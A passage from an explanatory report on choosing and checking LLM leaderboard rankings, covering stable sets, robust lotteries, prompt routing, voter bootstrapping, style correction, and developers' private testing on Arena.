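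The paper's algorithm for finding a stable set fills the places in rounds, with about half of them in the first round, a quarter in the next and so on. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm computes a lottery over possible sets of models, designed to suit the users who are not yet satisfied.
2. From the sets in this lottery, it keeps the one that leaves the fewest of those users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite model in that set is at least as good, in their view, as their favourite in about a quarter or more of the lottery's sets.
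3. It removes the satisfied users and repeats the process for the rest.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied, so the number of unsatisfied users falls faster than the number of places left for models. A simpler version for rankings adds one model per round.

For a set of *k* models, the algorithm provably limits the share of users who prefer an excluded model to at most about 16/*k*. This guarantee is weak, and it is uninformative for sets of 16 models or fewer, because 16/*k* is then at least 100%. The evidence for using the method on short lists therefore comes from simulations.

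One simulation used Arena's 2025 release to create artificial users who ranked 20 models. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories became a group of users, sized by its share of the votes. The group's typical ranking was the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category, and individual rankings varied around it. When they varied little, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for its top four and top five. With moderate variation, only the top five failed. With a lot of variation, there were no failures because no large group of users shared the same favourite any longer. Both versions of the new method passed in every setting.

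The failures were probably less serious than they sound, because local stability counts how many people would prefer an excluded model but doesn't measure how much they would gain from it. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in two categories with 30% of the users, but only sixth overall. That 30% is above the limit for choosing four or five models but below the limit for three, which matches the pattern of failures. However, the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, and both categories' second choices were in the overall top two.

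The method also cannot use votes that Arena has already collected, because it chooses which pair to show each person based on that person's earlier answers. In one run, the version that adds one model per round used 74,150 artificial users, who made a median of 5 comparisons and a maximum of 45. The version with the stronger guarantee used 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons. Real users would have to make that many comparisons and keep their preferences consistent whatever they asked about, whereas Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each.

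### Splitting traffic with a lottery

A company can also divide its traffic between models at random. A *maximal lottery* gives each model *i* a probability *p(i)* such that, for every opponent *j*,

sum over all models of *p(i)* × P(*i* beats *j*) ≥ 50%.

A model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. A Condorcet winner gets all the traffic, but if a cycle leaves no such winner, several models share the traffic. Exact copies of a model split the original's share, so a company can't gain by entering the same model many times, though it could under Borda.

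Khalaf and colleagues show that maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. In their example, English and Spanish speakers compare three models, with these win rates:

| Comparison | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

Suppose 49% of voters use English. Model 1's overall win rate against model 3 is then 0.49 × 80% + 0.51 × 20% = 49.4%, so model 3 narrowly beats model 1. Since model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, the three models form a cycle. In a three-way cycle, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 60 points between models 2 and 3, 1.2 points between models 3 and 1, and 60 points between models 1 and 2, so models 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%.

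If the English share rises to 51%, model 1 wins 50.6% of votes against model 3. This makes it the Condorcet winner, so its weight jumps from 49.5% to 100%. A two-point change in the mix of voters has moved half the traffic, although voters are almost evenly split between models 1 and 3 in both cases. Spanish speakers would notice, since they now always get model 1 and 80% of them prefer model 3.

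### Protecting each group

To prevent this, Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*. A robust lottery chooses the probabilities that make the lowest win rate, across all groups and all opponents, as high as possible. The ceiling is 50%, because any lottery ties with itself. In the example it gives model 1 a weight of 2/3, model 2 a weight of 1/3 and model 3 nothing. Its win rate among Spanish speakers against model 3 is

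2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%,

and among English speakers against model 1 it is 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 20% = 40%. No other opponent does better against it in either language.

| What users get | Lowest win rate, English | Lowest win rate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 for everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery with 49% English | 35% | 35% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |
| A separate maximal lottery for each language | 50% | 50% |

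In the last row, English speakers get model 1 and Spanish speakers are divided equally among the three models. This assignment beats the robust lottery in both languages, and a company could easily use it because it can see which language a prompt is in. A robust lottery is more useful when the company can't tell which group a user belongs to.

The example also shows that a better guarantee may not make users happier. The robust lottery sends a third of requests to model 2, although 80% of voters in each language prefer model 1. It includes model 2 because that model does well against model 3 in Spanish, which makes sense if the goal is never to lose badly to a rival. But most of the people affected would prefer that the company send those requests to model 1 instead.

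Evaluators can choose a compromise by deciding how far the mix of groups might shift. With no shift, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with an unlimited shift it protects every group fully. Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for the shift needed to allow for sampling error in the size of *K* groups, estimated from *n* votes, with 95% confidence:

√(*K*/*n*) + √(2 × ln 40 / *n*).

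They applied their method to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. For those four groups the formula gives 0.025, so sampling error justifies allowing for only about 2.5% of users to move between languages. Allowing for more is justified only if the evaluator expects the mix of users to change or wants to protect small groups for their own sake.

On all the Arena votes together, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. Their overall win rate fell by about 2 points between the votes used to choose the lottery and the held-back votes, compared with 6 points for the maximal lottery.

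The evidence that particular models suit particular languages is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models that voters in different languages ranked in opposite orders. In one of their strongest examples, English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini. But the Chinese result came from 5 votes, the Russian from 10 and the Polish from 17. If two models were equally good in every language, voters in the other three languages would all disagree with English voters about one time in eight by chance, which would produce many such cases among the 253 pairs of models.

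Robust lotteries are better suited to ethnic and political groups, since a company usually can't tell a user's ethnicity or politics from a prompt. Khalaf and colleagues tested both kinds of group on a later version of HUMAINE, limited to 15 models. With ethnic groups, robust lotteries again raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. With political groups (Democrats, Republicans, independents and Labour supporters), the weight also spread over more models. The smallest ethnic group had only 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models, so its win rate on a typical pair has a standard error of about 14 points. Khalaf and colleagues did not report results by age, which mattered more than ethnicity or politics in Petrova and colleagues' analysis.

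### Small portfolios

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* looks for a small set of rankings or models, called a *portfolio*, that together suit most voters. It starts by observing that 72% of the decisive votes in Arena's 2025 release cancel out (its abstract says nearly two-thirds). A vote for X over Y cancels one for Y over X, so if X wins by 60 to 40, 80 of the 100 votes cancel.

This finding is less striking than it seems. If 72% of votes cancel, 36% went to the less popular model in the pair and 64% to the more popular one. That agrees with Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the majority's choice on each pair matches 63.7% of votes. Voters with identical tastes would produce the same figure if each chose the better model 64% of the time. The paper also concludes that the top 50 models were practically indistinguishable, and it gives the win rate for a 50-point lead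 as 53%, when on Arena's scale it is 57%.

To build a portfolio, the researchers fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one for all voters and one for each language, language family, task type or combination of these with at least 50 votes. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. A *greedy algorithm* picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. With a threshold of 65%, five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

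The paper counts a vote as covered if any one of five rankings predicted it, so high coverage is weak support for its conclusion that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters of preferences. Five rankings that confidently picked winners by coin toss would cover 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97% of votes. The algorithm chose rankings from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic coding and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge, which are unlikely to represent the main types of Arena user. More likely, these rankings come from small groups and have widely spaced scores because they are based on few votes. A ranking of 52 models has 51 score differences to fit, so 50 votes are too few to test it. For the same reason, the close agreement the paper reports within languages may partly come from fitting and testing on the same votes.

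A fairer test would assign each vote to a ranking using only what the evaluator knew beforehand, such as the language and the task, and then check how well the rankings predict new votes.

The paper also builds portfolios of models. Each voter saw only two models, so the paper uses the rankings that best predicted their vote to estimate what they would have thought of the others. A model covers the vote if there is at least an 80% chance that the voter would have liked it as much as the winner.

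| Number of models | Greedy portfolio | Portfolio from an optimisation program | Top of the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 16.2% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| 6 | 61.1% | 39.3% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 51.9% | 34.5% |

By these figures, a portfolio needs four models to cover half the votes when they are chosen with the greedy method, and ten when they are chosen with the optimisation program. The columns are not fully comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in one and 16.2% in another.

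The last column shows why taking the top few models works badly. Adding the second model on the overall list, the early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised coverage by only 0.7 points. Yet in one run of the Arena-based simulation, the *Pluralistic Leaderboards* method that adds one model at a time placed this preview second. Under local stability, any model that is the first choice of enough people gets a place, even if a near-copy is already on the list. An evaluator who can include only three or four models should check how much each addition would improve on what users already have.

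### A ranking for each prompt

If preferences differ mainly because people ask for different things, the company can choose a model for each prompt. The simplest way is to rank the models separately for each type of task. In June 2026, for example, Arena introduced separate rankings for different kinds of web development. But narrow categories gather votes slowly. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Requests for SQL, a database language, made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting enough SQL votes would take up to about 800,000 votes across all prompts.

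Their alternative is to train a language model that reads a prompt and predicts a Bradley–Terry score for every AI model on that prompt. They took an existing language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs these scores, and trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. As in a standard Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two models' scores gives the probability that one beats the other, but here that probability depends on the prompt.

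The program can then send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, which is called *routing*. Suppose half of a company's prompts are about coding, where X leads Y by 1 unit, and half are requests for poems, where Y leads X by 0.5. X wins 73% of votes on coding and 38% on poems, or 55% overall, so an ordinary ranking puts X first. A router would use X for coding and Y for poems. Compared with X alone, it would tie on coding, because both use X, and win 62% of votes on poems. That averages to 56%, or a lead of 43 Elo points.

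The program ranks the models for a particular user by averaging the predicted win rates over the user's past prompts and fitting ordinary scores to the averages. For large categories such as mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts with no new votes were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes.

One version of the program also makes use of "both are bad" votes. It gives each model a strength *s* and predicts that

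P(both are bad) = 1 / [1 + s(X) + s(Y)].

If two models each had a strength of 1, raters would call both bad a third of the time. With strengths of 4, they would do so a ninth of the time. An ordinary ranking would show a tie in either case. An evaluator can use the strengths to find prompts on which no available model is good enough, so routing can't help much.

In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four sizes of their router on Arena as if each were a model. All four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model. The top router led it by 25 points, which implies a 54% win rate. When they compared each system's score in its weakest category, the lead was 51 points, or 57%. The router sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and creative ones to Gemini. The 25-point lead may be slightly too high, because the top router was one of the smaller ones, and Frick and colleagues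 attribute its unusually strong result to chance.

Arena now offers its own router. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, the router draws on more than five million votes, and a test version ranked first on Arena with a score of 1,500. This shows that the router suits the kind of people whose votes it learned from. A company with different users would need to test it on them.

### How much routing can gain

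Studies of accuracy help to show how much a router could add, because they record which models answered each question correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
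|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each question whenever one exists | 91.6 |

The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, which is most of the 5.1 points that could be gained by knowing which model is best at each kind of task. A company that uses models for a few clearly separate tasks could get much of this gain by testing models on each task and assigning the best one to it.

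The 91.6 in the last row is not a realistic target. If 33 models guessed at a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, but no router could predict which. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier estimates exaggerated what a perfect router could achieve because they used the highest of many noisy averages.

Some of the remaining gap may be real, but routers have trouble closing it. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached about the same accuracy. These methods learned which models were generally stronger, but not which would succeed on a particular hard question. More data, larger models for reading the prompt and further training added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The paper suggests letting candidate models start answering before the router chooses one, since the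 prompt alone may not show how difficult it will be for a given model.

### Matching users to models

A router that sees only the prompt can't satisfy two people who ask the same question and want different answers. If Maria and Samuel both ask whether to take a job in another city, it will send them to the same model. Giving the router their past prompts helps only if what they ask about reveals what kind of answer they like.

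Offering several models does little good unless the right people get them. In the divided population, giving everyone *a* gives 60% of users their favourite. If the company instead sent 60% of requests to *a* and 40% to *f* at random, the share would fall to

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%,

and the other 48% would get the model they like least. If it guessed which group each user belonged to, it would have to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than giving everyone *a*. Language is easy to detect, but demographic facts predict too little about people's preferences to be much use for this.

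Letting users choose avoids the guesswork. If everyone in the divided population tried *a* and *f* and kept the one they preferred, everyone would get their favourite. In practice people would need several tries, because a model that suits them may still give a poor answer to a particular question. Suppose a user compares two models on five prompts without knowing which is which, and keeps the one that wins more often. Someone who prefers one model's answers 75% of the time would end up with that model in 90% of cases. Someone who prefers its answers only 60% of the time would end up with it in 68% of cases, but the wrong choice would probably matter less to them.

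Comparing more models takes more votes per user, so a company should first narrow the list to two or three models that appeal to different people. It also needs a default for users who never choose, which could be the best single model for each language or task. Before paying to run the extra models for everyone, it can give some users only the default and others the choice, then compare how satisfied the two groups are.

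## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

A company that shortlists two or three models will probably start from a public ranking. The ranking's confidence intervals account for random variation in which votes were collected. But a model can also rank too high because a few enthusiasts voted many times, because it writes longer answers, or because its developer tested many versions and published the best one.

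### Resample people as well as votes

Suppose 100 people each compare models A and B ten times, and the 1,000 votes split evenly. If the votes were independent, the margin of error on A's win rate would be 3.1 percentage points. If each person always voted the same way, there would really be only 100 opinions, and the margin would be 9.8 points. Most data falls somewhere between. With *n* votes in total and *m* votes per person,

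effective number of votes = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. At ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 votes are worth 357 independent ones, and the margin is 5.2 points.

The evaluator can allow for repeat voters without knowing ρ by running the bootstrap on people instead of votes. This means drawing people at random, including every vote from each person drawn, refitting the scores, and repeating the process about a thousand times. If A comes first in only 70% of the runs, A and its closest rival are effectively tied. In Arena's 2025 release, an analyst can group votes only by session, so someone who came back on another day counts as a new person.

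Popular prompts cause a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that in a large sample of Arena prompts from late 2024 and early 2025, about 20% were duplicates. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it counts from the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes.

### Remove a few influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough.

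Their program starts with two closely ranked models and estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between them. It then removes the votes that help the leader most, refits the scores and checks whether the order has changed. Because it refits the scores, it never wrongly flags a ranking as weak, though it can miss some weak rankings. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

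The most influential votes are upsets. When the evaluator removes one vote, the model's score changes by roughly

(predicted chance of winning − actual result) / information in all the model's votes,

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes with an average of 0.2 units of information each, or 1,000 units in total. Removing a loss in a contest that it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by 0.95/1,000, or 0.17 points on Arena's scale. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by only 0.09 points.

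The two votes Huang and colleagues found were both upsets, in which one version of GPT-4 lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version overtook another version of GPT-4. In the example above, two such votes are worth only a third of a point, so they could change first place only if the two leaders were practically tied. With 5,000 votes for each model, the margin of error on the gap between two models is about 15 points. Reversing a lead that large would require removing about 90 upsets.

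Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other data:

| Data | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| American professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

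The basketball result suggests that careless voters are not the main cause, because basketball results don't depend on votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did better because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The check is still useful for a ranking that already has intervals, because in some of the data, a model alone in first place according to the intervals lost that position after a few removals.

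An evaluator should read the votes that the program finds. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both GPT-4 losses as untypical of users' preferences. That doesn't justify deleting them, because the voters may have had good reasons, and deleting surprising losses always helps the favourites. If the votes came from people who didn't read the responses, the evaluator should write a rule for detecting such people and apply it to all voters.

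### Length, formatting and tone

Kirk and colleagues tested whether features of a response, such as its length, its formatting and whether the model refused to answer, could predict PRISM's scores. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variance, but that could easily change a model's rank because a model tends to write in the same style every time. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the part that style predicts has a standard deviation of 25 × √0.06, or about 6 points. A model whose style was that much more popular than average would gain about 6 points on its average rating. PRISM's 50-word limit probably also reduced the effect of length.

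Arena has corrected for style since August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ(A) − θ(B) + γ × z),

z = (length of A's response − length of B's) / (length of A's response + length of B's).

Here σ is the usual curve that turns a score difference into a probability, and γ measures how much voters favour the longer response. Dividing by the combined length makes the length difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives a *z* of 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40. Similar terms cover headers, bold text and lists. The program estimates γ and the models' scores together. It can separate them because a model's responses vary in length, so the votes show whether the model wins more often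 when its response is longer than its opponent's.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.405. Suppose also that A's responses are always three times as long as B's, so *z* is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of the difference and leaves 0.155. If the responses were equally long, A would win only 54% of votes, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 27.

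When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading large ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts. Length mattered much more than any formatting feature. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to tone, adding terms for the number of emoji and for how positive or negative a response sounds.

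The correction can also remove too much. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be more accurate, and some of the effect of that accuracy on votes can be counted as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials as a remedy. The size of style's effect on votes also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped correcting its web search ranking by default because style affected votes differently there.

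It is also not obvious that an evaluator should always correct for style, since style can make an answer better or worse for users, who may find a long answer tiresome or like having tables. The best argument for correcting is Smith and colleagues' finding that length sways people more when they see two replies side by side, which voters do but ordinary users don't.

An evaluator should therefore fit the scores with and without the style terms. If the same model ranks first both times, style isn't determining the winner. If the top model changes, the evaluator can ask the two models for answers of similar length and collect new votes, or give each user only one of the models and compare ratings. Flattery and factual errors need separate tests because the style terms don't measure them.

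### Publishing the best of several attempts

Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each copy's score has a 95% interval of ±10 points, so its standard error is 10/1.96 = 5.1 points. With two copies, the scores will differ by 1.13 standard errors on average. The higher one will be half that distance above the true score, or 2.9 points. With more copies, the expected excess keeps growing:

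| Copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 7.9 points |
| 27 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 11.5 points |

In Arena's November table, ten points separated fourth place from tenth. New votes reduce the excess that lucky test votes added to a score, because new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. The excess halves if the score combines 3,000 test votes with 3,000 cast after the release, and disappears if the evaluator discards the test votes.

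*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how often developers tested unreleased models on Arena. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there, led the work. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models with samples collected directly from the site. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main text site and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the site for questions about images. The researchers found no unreleased models from universities. Developers did not have to publish these models' scores, so they could test many versions and release the one that did best.

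To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but it shows that luck alone can move a model several places. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. This 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so the higher-scoring version was probably better.

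### Unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how often Arena showed each developer's models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The 83 models that anyone could download, but whose training data or code was not fully open, received 30% combined.

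A model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer also sees more of what Arena's visitors ask. To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Training on Arena data therefore seems to make a model better at answering what Arena's visitors ask without making it more knowledgeable.

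Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model's score is based on the prompts people sent while it was active. In a simulation with four models, all four were ranked incorrectly when the mix of tasks changed halfway through and one model retired at that point.

### Arena's reply and what it changed

Arena rejected several of these findings. It said any developer could test as many private models as capacity allowed, and that larger companies tested more because they built more. It said it had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also denied that its policy was secret, since LMSYS (2024) had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because Arena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that developers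 could test several versions.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena reasonably objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points. Two versions chosen at random would then differ by about 73 points on average, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in November. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure for 50 identical copies in the table above.

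Arena also argued that finding a developer's best version is good. If one version really is better, choosing it benefits users too, but this favours developers who can test many versions. The winning version is the one that Arena's visitors like best, which may not suit other users. On training data, Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

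Arena has changed some of its rules. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, for a time, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena marked the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that had first appeared anonymously. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test several versions, and a public list records every retired model. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can no longer stop the test.

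The policy still doesn't require developers to publish the scores of private versions, and it lets them withdraw a private model during testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, and Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers, so a company that tests more still gets more data.

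A buyer can wait until a score is no longer labeled preliminary. An evaluator who runs a separate study can avoid the problem by letting each developer enter only one version, or by using one set of votes to choose the best version and a different set to score it.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 after a version of its Maverick model had done very well on Arena. It then emerged that Meta had released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect, and added the public version to the site. It also said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to tighten the rules.

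No statistical check on the votes would have caught this, because the votes were genuine and the score was correct for the model that people saw. Arena now requires a developer who wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A buyer should still compare the exact name and version in the ranking with those of the model on sale. Even a small difference in settings can matter. Arena's November table and its updates often give a model's effort level, and a buyer who pays for a lower level may get worse answers.

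### Careless and dishonest voters

Careless voters mostly make models look more alike. If 10% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%, and a 70-point lead shrinks to 63 points. When models are close, though, random votes can change their order. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

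Dishonest voters do more damage because they all push in the same direction. Huang and colleagues also cite research showing that a few hundred dishonest votes out of 1.7 million could change the top of Arena's ranking. Other researchers showed that an attacker can often recognise a model from its responses, so hiding the models' names gives only limited protection. The usual defences are to make voters log in, limit how often they can vote, and look for suspicious patterns.

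Arena counts only votes that people cast before they learn the models' names. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently and reported that the rankings barely changed. This is reassuring about the votes that the filters catch, but it doesn't measure the effect of dishonest votes that look normal.

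A filter can also remove honest people with unusual tastes. In the earlier example of five users, Samuel was the only one who liked model C best, and a filter for odd votes might have excluded him. An evaluator should therefore choose the filters before seeing the scores, and report the ranking with and without them. In a paid study, recruiting known participants and limiting each to one account prevents most organised cheating.

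### Who pays for the ranking

In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. By June 2026, Angelopoulos reported, the evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin notes that customers pay by usage, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. In October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, so it could lose a large customer by ranking that customer's models low.

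Arena argues that the paid service supports the public ranking without influencing it. Angelopoulos calls the site "free and independent", and when the company announced its October funding, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Arena also points out that it has published its scoring program and some of the votes, so outsiders can check its work. Its policy makes no exception for paying customers. The company also has a commercial reason to be honest, since few developers would pay for evaluations from a site whose rankings nobody believed.

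*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared five months before Arena's paid service began, so it doesn't show that payment buys a better rank. But outsiders can't fully rule that out, because without all the votes they can't check which ones Arena removed or how often it showed each model. The public program only shows how Arena turns votes into scores. Payment could also affect the ranking even if Arena is honest, because a customer who gets a detailed analysis of why visitors prefer a rival's model can use it to build a model that those visitors will like more.

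A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running a small blind test among its own users. With 400 votes on two shortlisted models, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. A test of that size can't confirm the small gaps at the top of Arena's list, but it can reveal a large disagreement with the list. In November, for example, Arena's scores implied that Gemini 4 Carbon would beat MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56.6% of the time. If only 45% of the buyer's own users preferred Gemini, the buyer should trust their votes over the public ranking.

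## Testing what preference votes do not measure

A blind test among a buyer's own users shows which model they prefer. But people can prefer a response because it flatters them or because they didn't notice it was wrong. More votes won't reveal this, since voters can judge only what they notice in the few minutes they spend with the models. To find out whether the preferred model also serves people well, an evaluator has to measure other things directly, such as accuracy and flattery.

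### Errors that readers miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts, most of them by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of material the user had supplied lowered it much less.

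One reason is that people miss such errors, especially in confident writing. In a second experiment, Hosking and his co-authors gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive responses. Excluding refusals, the researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious ones were shorter and claimed less. Crowdworkers thought the cautious responses had more errors, so a model that became more accurate by claiming less would have seemed less accurate to them.

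The models in this study are long out of date, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

### Good charts and sound analysis

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes a voting site for data analysis. A user uploads data and a question, and two models each write a full report, which takes about 12 minutes on average and runs to 13 pages. The user then votes without knowing which model wrote which report. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Among votes with a stated reason, 61% cited completeness, 48% accuracy and 32% better charts. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes that cited accuracy.

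Sun and colleagues then had three AI judges vote on 500 of the same pairs. Each judge agreed with the user about two-thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more figures in 70% of pairs, compared with an average of 57% for the judges. The judges' explanations put more weight on validation and statistical support. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users picked it in 41%. In one case, a user preferred a report with stronger charts to one that took care not to treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference.

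This is weaker evidence against the users than it looks. With 37 pairs, the margin of error on the 41% is 16 percentage points, so users may have been equally likely to choose either report. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so it isn't surprising that they usually voted for it. Statisticians would have been a better authority on which report was more correct.

Replacing voters with AI judges would introduce other biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. On DSArena, the judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking, though some of that mismatch is chance, since each model had about 83 comparisons. An evaluator who needs correct analyses should test the models on problems with known answers, or pay specialists to check a sample of reports. The users'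 votes are still useful for judging how well a report communicates.

### Checking claims one by one

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that someone could check on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the software adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers. The response with the higher average probability wins on factuality, by more if the gap is larger:

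A's factuality result = σ([average for A's claims − average for B's claims] / *T*),

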